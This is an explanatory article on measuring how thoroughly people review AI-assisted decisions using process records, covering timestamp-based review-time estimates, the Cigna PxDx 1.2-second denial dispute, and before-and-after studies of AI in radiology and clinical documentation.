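# Measuring how deeply people review AI-assisted decisions from process records

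## What review depth is and why records can miss it

In an AI-assisted decision, a person signs after an AI system has done part of the work, usually by drafting a recommendation, scoring the case or flagging it for attention. Hospitals, insurers, software companies and government offices all make decisions this way. The signature is meant as a safeguard, since the person can notice when the AI gets a case wrong and change the outcome. How well this works depends on review depth, which is how much the person independently checks the case before signing, counting only checks that could change the outcome.

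"Independent" means the person examines the evidence itself, such as the medical file or the payslips, rather than only rereading the AI's summary of it. "Of a kind that could change the outcome" excludes work like tidying the wording of a draft letter, which can take a long time without correcting a wrong decision.

An organisation normally has process records to hand instead, which are the traces a decision process routinely leaves, such as timestamps, approvals, edits and comments. Arranged in a table, these traces form an event log. Process mining, a branch of data analysis, uses event logs to reconstruct how work moves through an organisation. In *Extracting and Pre-Processing Event Logs*, Fahland (2022) explains that each event needs a time, an activity (what happened) and a case (the claim, order or patient it happened to). Most logs also record who acted. Fahland defines an event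 as a discrete observation made by a sensor, a system or a human, so work that none of them observed has no row in the log. What the log shows also depends on what the analyst chooses as the case. For example, choosing the officer instead of the claim gives a picture of each officer's day from the same data.

### One claim, before and after

A hypothetical benefits office decides 1,000 claims a month. At first, an officer opens each claim, reads the file and decides. Then the office buys an AI system that reads the file and drafts a recommendation, which the officer must approve. These are the four lines in the office's log for one claim under each arrangement, without the claim number and date.

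| Activity | User | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| received | System | Mon 09:02 | Mon 09:02 |
| opened | Officer 7 | Tue 10:15 | Tue 10:15 |
| approved | Officer 7 | Tue 10:41 | Tue 10:41 |
| sent | System | Tue 10:45 | Tue 10:45 |

Before the AI, the officer spent those 26 minutes on the file and compared the claimant's payslips with the income on the form. With the AI, the officer read the draft, found it sensible, took a phone call with the claim still on the screen, and approved. (A real log would rarely match to the minute. The times agree here to keep the example clean.)

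The office's software records a row when somebody opens a claim and another when somebody approves it, because those steps move the claim forward. It doesn't record somebody comparing a payslip with a form, because that step doesn't move the claim forward. The AI took over work done between opening and approval, so the records still contain the same two rows.

A fuller record isn't necessarily better evidence of review. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes the software that disability examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use for initial decisions. Examiners work through fixed screens and required fields, and their answers produce a standardised explanation that judges later read as part of the official record. Talbert worries that lines of reasoning the software closes off leave no trace for a court to ask about. In the benefits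 office, if the AI also fills in the "reasons" field, the record becomes longer and better written but provides no more evidence that the officer thought about the decision.

Nevada has a similar arrangement for unemployment appeals. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the software compares a hearing transcript with past cases and the law and recommends a decision in about two minutes. A state appeals referee can then spend three to five minutes checking it. An official said the same work used to take hours, though the state estimates that approvals became only four times faster, a smaller gain than a drop from hours to five minutes would suggest. The Nevada Independent reports that the referee must sign off on the tool's ruling. A log with good timestamps would show that the work now takes less time, but not whether five minutes is enough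 to notice a misapplied statute.

### Presence, effort and detection

People take a sign-off as proof that the reviewer was present, made an effort, and would have caught an error. These are separate claims, and a log supports some much better than others.

Logs are good at recording that a person was present. Unless colleagues share a login, "approved, Officer 7" is decent evidence that Officer 7 had the claim and pressed the button. Official assurances often establish no more than this. An official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim, as reported in FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns*. At the same hearing, a congresswoman cited staff cuts of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. Both statements can be true, because the official's would hold however little time each remaining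 examiner had. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns policymakers against confusing "human presence with human judgment". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses a harsher term, "fictional human oversight", for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while its substance weakens.

Effort is harder to establish. Some of the best evidence comes from medication checks, which long predate generative AI. On many hospital wards, a second nurse must verify a medicine before the first nurse gives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021) had observers follow 298 nurses through 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses skipped it or left it incomplete for only 231, so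 a compliance report would have looked excellent. But only 36 checks, 1.0% of those required, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning one nurse had shared information that could influence the other.

For the doses with a required check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.21, so primed checks may still have a modest benefit. The nurses spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each double-check, but the checks mostly lacked independence. An officer who reads the AI's draft before the file is in much the same position as the second nurse.

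An ethnographic study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, suggests how this happens. Two registered nurses had to sign for a medicine, but staff and time were short, so primed checking developed as a way to get both signatures. One nurse asked why anyone should repeat the whole process when the dose had been the same for three shifts. Signatures can mislead researchers too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, point out that studies often measure adherence by whether a second check is documented, regardless of its quality.

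Even a record that describes the effort in detail may not match what was done. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the notes of nine trainee emergency physicians with what observers saw and heard in 180 patient encounters. The observations corroborated 38.5% of the symptom groups that the notes listed as reviewed and 53.2% of the body systems listed as examined. The study covered only nine trainees, and observers can miss things, so the gap does not measure how many entries were false. Records can also omit work that was done, and careful routine work may leave less evidence than a carelessly ticked box. In *Documentation of adherence to infection prevention best practice in patient records*, hospital staff explained that they write down deviations and leave out what is self-evident. One nurse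 gave the example of hand hygiene, which nobody notes unless something goes wrong.

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for years. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, covers, among other things, managers who review figures and sign them off. According to the alert, confirming that somebody signed "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. Auditors have to look at how the manager identifies and investigates differences, how big a difference must be before the manager pursues it, and whether the manager is competent to judge. They also may not infer that the review is effective from the fact that their own tests of the accounts found no misstatements.

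Unlike presence or effort, detection concerns what a reviewer would have done if the AI's draft had been wrong. When the draft is right, an officer who checks everything and an officer who checks nothing approve the same claim for the same amount. Their decisions can differ only when the draft is wrong, and the log doesn't record whether it was. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which included an invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in. One error is far too few to give a detection rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer catches. But all six physicians produced a finished note, and someone comparing the notes with the draft could tell who had missed the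 error only by already knowing that the treatment was invented.

Review depth is the part of a reviewer's effort that makes it possible to detect errors. It doesn't guarantee detection, since an officer can read the whole file and still not know the rule that the draft gets wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that successful error detection depends on how detectable the error is, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which is about AI developers automating their own research, focuses on the overseer and argues that approval is meaningful only if the approver understands the system. Laws that ask for meaningful human involvement have a similar aim.

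Deep review also takes time, which reviewers may not have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the reviewer time that one case needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available at that depth. Suppose a claim in the benefits office needs half an hour. A month's 1,000 claims then need 500 hours. If the office has only 250, it can review 500 claims properly or spend 15 minutes on each of the 1,000, and the log can still show 1,000 approvals either way. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, but research on patent examiners gives it some support. After promotions that cut their hours per application, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. Naito also notes that an institution observes only the errors its reviewers catch. An office whose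 officers stop catching errors may therefore believe that it has fewer of them.

Automation bias, as well as lack of time, might lead a conscientious officer to miss an error that the file plainly contradicts. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that contradicts it. Drawing on older research on aviation and monitoring tasks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, in which people overlook problems that the system fails to flag or act on its wrong advice. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell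 from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, even though they had the images in front of them. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so these figures don't transfer directly to a clinic.

### The same log with deeper review

The four identical lines are equally consistent with review having become deeper. An officer who distrusts the new system may check every sentence of the draft against the file, which could be more checking than the officer did before the system was introduced. Physicians may be doing something similar. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers conclude that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than they would spend writing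 their own. Some of that editing could be for tone, which takes effort but involves little depth of review.

The work behind a single step can change a lot without changing how the step is described. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses AI to match the health condition that a benefit claimant enters with an official list, and a human agent then reviews the case and makes the final decision. *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*, in The Independent, reports that the first version of the tool, used from 2020 to 2024, got 35% of matches right and left agents to correct the other 65%. The department says 87% are now correct. "Agent decides" describes the step equally well under both versions, although agents had five times as many wrong matches to correct under the first. The department also says it has trained staff not to "simply accept the result", but this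 doesn't show how closely they review each case.

Reviewers can also shift their time to harder cases. Suppose officers at the benefits office used to spend half an hour on every claim, and with the AI they spend ten minutes on each of 800 simple claims and 110 minutes on each of 200 difficult ones. The total is still 500 hours and 1,000 approvals. Whether this is an improvement depends on where the errors are, and if the AI makes its mistakes on claims that look simple, the change could make review worse. A result from the hospital study suggests that checking by choice can be worth more than checking by rule. Westbrook and colleagues found errors less likely (odds ratio 0.71) where nurses double-checked a dose even though policy didn't require it. But the nurses chose which doses to check, so the comparison may partly reflect those choices.

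Sometimes an AI changes the mix of cases before any officer opens a file. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review, while staff still make the decisions. The Administrative Fairness Lab, which has questioned the use of such tools, says 21% of reviews find a payment error. If the model selects well, reviewers will face more claims with errors and that share should rise, but the log entries will look the same.

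The benefits office therefore has three questions to answer. The first is how far its existing records can narrow the range of possible review depth. For example, if a reviewer approved a case four seconds after opening it, they can't have read the file. The second is what further evidence would show the checking itself, such as extra log entries or errors the office plants to see who catches them. The third is whether the 1,000 decisions a month got better or worse.

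## Estimating review time from timestamps and sign-offs

Many systems record only when somebody finished a step. Suppose the benefits office's log had no "opened" row, and Officer 7's only entry for the claim was the approval at 10:41 on Tuesday. The office could still estimate the longest time the officer could have spent on it. The officer couldn't start on the claim before it was ready, and presumably didn't start before finishing the previous one, so the review took at most the time from the later of those two moments to 10:41.

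Process mining uses this rule to fill in start times that are missing or unreliable. Chapela-Campa and Dumas (2022), in *Repairing Activity Start Times to Improve Business Process Simulation*, build on earlier work by Wombacher and colleagues and give the rule as three formulas. In slightly simplified notation, with end(x) for the logged completion time of a task x, they are:

- available(x) = max { end(y) : the same person did y and x, and end(y) < end(x) }
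- ready(x) = max { end(y) : y and x belong to the same case, y does not run in parallel with x, and end(y) < end(x) }
- start(x) = max { available(x), ready(x) }

The estimated duration is end(x) − start(x). The formula for ready(x) leaves out tasks parallel to x because neither task has to wait for the other. For instance, a warehouse can pack a parcel before or after it writes the invoice, so finishing the invoice doesn't make the parcel ready to pack.

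Here is the rule applied to three claims that Officer 7 approved on Tuesday.

| Claim | Ready | Officer's previous approval | Approved | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mon 09:02 | Tue 10:05 | Tue 10:41 | 36 minutes |
| B | Tue 11:30 | Tue 10:41 | Tue 11:42 | 12 minutes |
| C | Mon 14:20 | Tue 11:42 | Tue 13:02 | 80 minutes |

The officer opened claim A, the one from the earlier example, at 10:15, so the estimate includes ten minutes spent on something else. Measuring claim B from the previous approval alone would give 61 minutes, but the AI's draft only arrived at 11:30. The 80 minutes for claim C probably include lunch.

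Chapela-Campa and Dumas also use the rule when a log has start times, because people often begin work before they use the system. In their example, the log showed a worker starting a delivery at 11:15:07 and finishing at 14:37:06. The worker's previous task had ended the day before and the parcel was ready at 11:11:05, so the rule moves the start back to 11:11:05, which adds about four minutes to the recorded duration.

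Chapela-Campa and Dumas knowingly count rest between tasks as part of the work because their method is meant for simulating a process, for example to predict how long customers would wait if orders doubled. An order waits just as long whether the worker is busy with it or resting. The difference matters a lot for review depth, so an office should treat the estimate as an upper limit on active time, not a measurement of it. Chapela-Campa and Dumas tried six versions of the method on eight real event logs and checked whether simulations built from the repaired logs resembled the originals. For six of the eight logs, at least one version reproduced the timing of events better than the unrepaired log did. This is a good result for simulation, but it doesn't show that people were working during the minutes the method added.

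The method also includes an optional cap, which shortens any estimate that exceeds, say, five times the typical duration of the activity. This would shorten the estimate for the first claim on Wednesday morning, which otherwise runs from Tuesday's last approval and includes the whole night. But it would also shorten the estimate for the claim on which an officer really did spend three hours, which may have had the deepest review of the week, so an office measuring review should be wary of the cap. Working hours and login times are a safer way to exclude nights. The office also needs each claim's arrival time, because the first task in a case has no earlier task to show when it became ready.

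### Why estimates for single cases go wrong

The ceiling holds only if officers finish one claim before starting the next. Suppose an officer reads ten claims between 09:00 and 10:00 and then approves all ten, six seconds apart. The rule assigns the full hour to the first claim and six seconds to each of the other nine. The total is right, but an auditor who saw those nine approvals could wrongly accuse the officer of not reading the claims. An officer who spent the hour on the phone and then approved ten unread claims would leave the same log. Batch sign-off, in which a person approves several cases together or within moments of each other, is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't by itself show that nobody read the files.

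When tasks overlap, logged durations can overstate the time a person worked, even if the log has both start and end times. Estrada-Torres, Camargo and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Business Process Simulation Models in the Presence of Multitasking*, describe a person with four overlapping tasks whose logged durations add up to 280 minutes, although only 150 minutes passed between the start of the first and the end of the last. They divide each overlapping stretch equally among the open tasks. If two tasks are open together for 65 minutes, each receives 32.5. The adjusted durations then add up to 150 minutes.

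Estrada-Torres and colleagues choose equal shares because logs seldom record how people divide their attention. The 150 minutes come from the log, but the equal split is an assumption. An officer with two claims on the screen may have read one carefully and never looked at the other. Heavy multitasking also seems to make the start-time rule work less well. Chapela-Campa and Dumas found no improvement in the timing of events in two logs. In one of these, from a government agency, people had more than one task open for 95% of their working time.

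Work outside the system is harder to correct for, because it leaves nothing in the log to adjust. An officer may read a printed file or settle a doubtful point with a colleague, and the approval that follows will look hasty. Late recording can also make reviews look hasty. A doctor may make decisions throughout a shift and enter them at the end, or a program may collect approvals during the day and write them to the database at midnight, so that hundreds of decisions carry almost the same time. An analyst who doesn't know which action sets the timestamp can easily mistake these delayed entries for careless reviews.

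### Dividing the session by the number of cases

A cruder calculation avoids most of these problems. If a reviewer signs 120 cases in a two-hour session and does all the work on them in that session, the average active time is at most one minute per case. In general, if the session lasts T minutes and the reviewer signs n cases, the total active time is at most T, so the average is at most T/n.

The order and spacing of the signatures don't affect the bound. The reviewer may read everything first and sign at the end, or switch between files, and the total review time is still at most two hours. Breaks lower the true average further below the bound.

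The bound applies only to the average time per case, so the reviewer could have spent an hour on one of the 120 cases. But Naito's constraint on reviewer time also applies here. If reading a file takes at least m minutes, the reviewer can have read at most T/m files in a session of T minutes. At ten minutes per file, the reviewer can have read at most 12 of the 120, whichever ones they chose.

The estimate's weak point is that it assumes all the work took place in the session. If the reviewer might have read some files earlier in the day, the office can use the whole eight-hour day instead. The average is then at most four minutes, and the reviewer can have read at most 48 files. This bound is weaker but harder to dispute. The session should also start at login, not at the first approval, since the reviewer may have read the first file, or all of them, before approving anything.

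To draw a conclusion from the bound, the office needs a realistic minimum time for the task. It could time a fast, experienced officer opening a typical claim, finding the payslips and comparing them with the form. Reading speeds from a textbook would be less useful, because few claims require the officer to read every page.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has had a long public dispute over a figure of this kind. Its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") process checks bills for certain low-cost tests after the patient has had them. Software compares the procedure on the bill with the diagnosis, and Cigna pays automatically if the two match its list. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director (a doctor who reviews claims for the insurer), who signs the denial.

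In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

*Congressional Committee, Regulators Question Cigna System That Lets Its Doctors Deny Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) attributes the 1.2-second figure to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked, but doesn't show the calculation. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Cigna's monthly spreadsheets in more detail. Those for January and February 2022 gave each type of task a "handle time". For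 a prior authorization, in which the insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment, it was four minutes. Cigna said the handle time was the average its doctors took, but Debby Day, a former medical director, and others said it was the most time doctors were supposed to take.

It's unclear from the stories whether the 1.2 seconds is also a handle time. If it is, the same disagreement applies to it, since it could be the average time doctors took or the maximum the company wanted them to take. Cigna also said the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate, but wouldn't say where.

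Even the units have caused confusion. The ProPublica story had a counter showing how many claims Cigna's doctors could have denied while the reader was on the page. A printout in the files of the North Dakota Legislature (2025) shows 6,618 denials after 5,515 seconds, which is 1.2 claims per second. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the counter would have shown about 4,600 denials.

The number of denials allows a check that doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure. According to ProPublica, one medical director denied 121,000 PxDx claims in January and February 2022. If the doctor had worked eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months and done nothing else, the average would be just under 10 seconds per claim. Twelve hours a day on all 59 days would give 21 seconds. For another director, with more than 63,000 denials, the eight-hour calculation gives less than 19 seconds. These bounds depend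 on the counts being correct. Former Cigna doctors said the figures represented total denials, and Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about them.

Ten seconds may be enough to compare two codes, but not to read a medical record. Whether such a short review is a failure depends partly on what the doctor was supposed to review, which is largely what Cigna's public defence is about. In a July press release, Cigna (2023) said that media reports had misrepresented a process for speeding up payments to doctors. On a page of "key facts", Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and only matches codes, without algorithms or AI. The company also says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. Becker's reports in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* that the directors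 receive no more than 50 of these claims at a time, which would take one minute at 1.2 seconds each.

When a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents in May 2023, the company sent ProPublica four objections to its reporting. As Rucker and colleagues describe them, the objections concerned the difference between denying care and denying payment, doctors' incentives, the savings, and how many claims go through PxDx, but not the 1.2-second figure. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) later denied the paragraph that contains the figure, without giving an alternative. It also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

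Matching codes can miss evidence in a patient's medical record. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test in a letter signed by the medical director with the 121,000 denials, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary. ProPublica reports that Cigna eventually paid. We can infer little about the other 300,000 denials from this one.

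The lawsuit began in California in July 2023 and was still going in late 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) narrowed it considerably. Three plaintiffs couldn't pursue their claims about PxDx because, according to Cigna's records, their bills had never gone through it. A Cigna medical officer testified that a PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and there were no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary.

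According to Courthouse News, the judge also dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits but allowed others to proceed, including one that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. The plaintiffs say their plans promised that a medical director would decide what is medically necessary. The judge refused to read that promise as fulfilled whenever "a medical director pushes the button". At that stage a court generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling didn't establish how long anybody spent on a claim.

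By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that the two sides were sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the schedule both sides proposed in August, arguments over that request would run until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

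### Measuring activity click by click

Some systems record much more than approvals. Electronic health records, the software in which doctors and nurses read and write patients' notes, can log individual clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. A hospital with such a log can estimate active time from these actions instead of from the gaps between signatures, but it still has to decide how to count the time between actions. A doctor who hasn't touched the mouse for a minute may be reading a test result or may have left the room.

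The usual solution is an inactivity cut-off, the longest gap between two inputs that still counts as active time. One vendor's measure uses 5 seconds, while some studies have used 5 minutes. The choice of cut-off can make the estimated time several times longer or shorter.

Suppose an officer in the benefits office has a claim open for ten minutes. Clicking and scrolling, with gaps of a second or two, takes up two of them. Six pauses of 40 seconds, in which the officer reads payslips without touching anything, take another four. A phone call about something else takes the last four. If the office leaves out every gap longer than 5 seconds, it gets two minutes of active time. If it accepts gaps of up to 5 minutes, it gets ten. The right answer is six. A cut-off of one minute would produce it, but only because the reading pauses in this example are all shorter than a minute and the phone call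 is longer. (Some software counts the first few seconds of a long gap before it stops the clock. With a 5-second limit, that would add 35 seconds here.)

A short cut-off discards quiet reading, which may be most of what a careful reviewer does. AI drafting can make this worse because officers who used to type out their reasons now mainly read. Their measured active time could fall sharply with a 5-second cut-off even if they give each claim as much attention as before. An office that has to choose a cut-off should calculate its results with several and check whether the conclusion changes.

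It should also check the log against direct observation, by having someone sit beside a few officers with a stopwatch and record when they work on each claim. The comparison has to be made claim by claim, because if the log misses ten minutes on one claim and wrongly adds ten to another, the day's total will match even though the times for both claims are wrong. A log that passes this test is good evidence of time spent at the screen, but neither the log nor the observer can show whether the officer is thinking about the payslips.

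### What a short or a long time can prove

All these estimates assume that the timestamps are genuine. In 2021 the audit regulator PCAOB fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 over sign-offs in its audit work papers. Staff had changed the date settings on their computers, so the papers showed them completing or reviewing work earlier than they had. Taking the time from a central server would prevent this, but a reviewer could still leave a file open for ten minutes just to meet the organisation's standard for a proper review.

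Time pressure can also work in the other direction. Cigna's monthly spreadsheets included a score for each doctor. Rucker and Armstrong could reproduce it for 87% of the doctors by multiplying the number of cases by their handle times and dividing by the hours worked. With a handle time of four minutes, a doctor who decided 15 prior authorizations in an hour would score 100%. One who decided 20 would score 133%, and can't have averaged more than three minutes on each. Cigna said this formula may be inaccurate and that the score wasn't a measure of speed.

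Day had one of the lower scores. She said she used the extra time to read patients' records and caught mistakes in the files nurses had prepared. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, when the patient's injury was to the hip. A doctor who simply copied the nurse's wording would have denied the claim faster and scored higher.

Day's account suggests why very short times are informative. If finding the relevant page takes at least two minutes, and the reviewer can't have spent more than 40 seconds on the case, then the reviewer didn't find it. This holds only if the reviewer hadn't seen the file before and did no work outside the period measured. A short time also rules out only the checks that need the file, since a reviewer can notice an impossible date of birth in a few seconds.

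A long review time is much weaker evidence of a careful review than a short time is of a cursory one. The nurses in the children's hospital spent several minutes on double-checks that were hardly ever independent, and Officer 7 was on the phone for part of the time the claim was open.

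## Comparing review time before and after AI adoption

A change in review time seems more informative than a single measurement. Suppose the officers at the benefits office averaged 26 minutes per claim before the AI and now average 13. The drop could mean that they check half as much, but it has several other possible explanations.

Review time may have fallen because the AI now finds the documents officers need. If it puts the payslips next to the income field, an officer who used to spend ten minutes looking for them can make the same comparison much sooner. The claims may have become easier, for instance because the AI now sends difficult ones to a specialist team. Officers may also have become faster with practice, as they would with any new form. Or the log may now start timing later in the review. If the new software shows the draft in a preview pane, officers can read it before they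 open the claim and start the clock.

These causes can also cancel each other out. An officer could check less and still take as long as before, because reading the draft also takes time. The office wants to know how long the same claims would take today without the AI. It can't observe that directly, so it needs a proxy.

### When nobody measured the baseline

The simplest comparison is with a baseline, the same measurement taken before the AI was adopted or in comparable cases without it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) lacked one, even though it followed 461,818 women through Germany's breast screening programme. Two radiologists read each woman's scans, and each could choose between an ordinary viewer and one with AI. The AI viewer labelled some scans "normal" in the worklist.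 If a radiologist cleared a scan that the AI had scored as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans with the "normal" label, 30 seconds for unclassified scans and 99 seconds for scans with a safety alert. The control group has no reading times because only the AI viewer could record them, so we can't tell whether the label saved time or whether radiologists stopped looking closely once they saw it. A scan with nothing suspicious on it is probably quick to read even without the label. The 99 seconds presumably include the second look that the alert prompted.

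In the AI group, 8,032 of the 154,891 examinations labeled "normal" still went to a conference of radiologists, who discuss a case if either reader finds it suspicious. Twenty of these women had cancer. However, in more than half of the AI group's examinations, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so the reader who didn't use it may have flagged these cases.

An organisation that has already adopted AI can sometimes get a baseline for review time from old logs, if the software recorded the same steps in the same way before adoption. Otherwise, it has to find colleagues who still work without the AI, or cases still handled without it, for comparison.

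### Changes in the mix of cases

A baseline can mislead if the mix of cases has changed since it was measured. Suppose simple claims take an officer 20 minutes and difficult ones 40. With 500 of each, the average is 30 minutes. If the AI's triage changes the mix to 800 simple and 200 difficult claims, the average falls to 24 minutes, although officers spend as long as before on each type.

An analyst can correct for this by averaging review time separately for each type of claim, then weighting both periods' averages by the pre-adoption mix of claims. In this example, the adjusted average is 30 minutes in both periods. The correction works only if the categories mean the same thing before and after adoption. If officers used to decide which claims were simple and the AI now does, "simple" may describe different claims.

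Reviewers can also change the mix of cases themselves. Some of the German radiologists read the scans labelled "normal" in the AI viewer and switched to the ordinary viewers for the rest, because those had better zoom and made it easier to share annotations with colleagues. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had the "normal" label, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The mean reading time was 39 seconds for scans with the label and 67 seconds for the others. If those means held in both groups, the difference in mix alone would make the AI group's average nearly two seconds shorter.

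Eisemann and colleagues could correct their cancer detection figures for this because the AI had scored every scan, including those in the control group, whose radiologists never saw the result. They gave the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group, judging by who read them and how the AI had labelled them. After this correction, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. The benefits office could prepare for a similar correction by running its AI silently for a month before showing officers any drafts, so that it has the AI's label for claims that officers decided without it.

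### Practice and chance

Researchers can remove differences in case mix by giving the same people the same cases twice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists shared the reading of 758 women's mammograms, first without AI and then with it after a six-week break. Half of the women had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. The mean time for a double reading fell from 21 to 13 seconds. Sensitivity, the share of cancers the radiologists caught, fell from 81% to 75%. Specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 67% to 86%.

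The radiologists spent less time and missed more cancers with the AI, which looks like shallower review, and automation bias may well have played a part. But they also recalled 94 fewer women for further tests, and only 23 of those 94, in net terms, had cancer. If they had dropped recalls at random, about 71% of those women would have had cancer. So the AI seems to have helped them choose whom to clear. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that it moved the radiologists towards its own threshold, which the researchers had set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

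*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a Singapore study in which 17 radiologists read 500 mammograms, again half of them with cancer. With AI, the junior residents' average time fell from 70 to 50 seconds per case, but their sensitivity rose instead of falling, from 56.9% to 61.6%. Reading time can therefore fall sharply whether readers catch more cancers or fewer.

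In both studies the readers worked without AI first, so practice may explain part of the time saved. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this, although they shuffled the cases and left a month between the two rounds. A crossover design, in which half of the readers start with the AI, would spread the effect of practice evenly between reading with and without AI. Averages can also hide large differences between readers. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median time per case fell from 6 to 3 seconds with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy, but two of the six readers hardly sped up.

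Chance can also make review times appear to improve, especially among the slowest reviewers. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, studied a tool at NYU Langone Health that summarises a patient's earlier notes before an appointment. Among 17 clinicians with complete data, average chart review time fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds. The change wasn't statistically significant (P = .22), and six clinicians took longer than before.

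The six clinicians who were slowest at first went from 5:58 to 5:09 minutes, while the other 11 saved one second. Regression to the mean could explain this difference. Some clinicians probably looked slow because their patients in the first three months happened to have long records, so their times would tend to fall in the next three months whatever tool they used. Silberlust and colleagues say they can't rule this out without a control group, so the comparison doesn't establish that the tool helps slow readers most. The same caution applies to the before-and-after comparison in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, where auditors of mental health notes went from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes per note.

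The clinicians' survey answers are better evidence of how deeply they reviewed charts than their review times are. Five of the 22 clinicians in the pilot said they sometimes skipped the full notes because of the summary. Clinicians also reported 13 of 444 summaries as inaccurate, including one that said a patient wasn't taking an anticoagulant when they were. A clinician who skipped the notes could have missed that error, yet the average chart review was only 18 seconds shorter.

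### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

A comparison group lets an organisation remove trends unrelated to the AI. Suppose one team at the benefits office gets the AI and another doesn't, and both review the same kind of routine claim.

| Team | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 300 seconds | 180 seconds | −120 seconds |
| Comparison | 300 seconds | 270 seconds | −30 seconds |

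The comparison team became 30 seconds faster without any AI, perhaps because the office had simplified its form. The AI team would presumably have become 30 seconds faster without AI too. Subtracting this change from the AI team's total change gives an estimated AI effect of −120 − (−30) = −90 seconds. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

The comparison assumes that without the AI, both teams' review times would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. The office can't test this directly, but it can check whether the teams' times changed by similar amounts in the months before adoption, and whether anything else affected only one team. For example, if managers passed the AI team's difficult claims to the comparison team, the comparison team's 270 seconds would be too high, and the AI would appear to save more time than it did.

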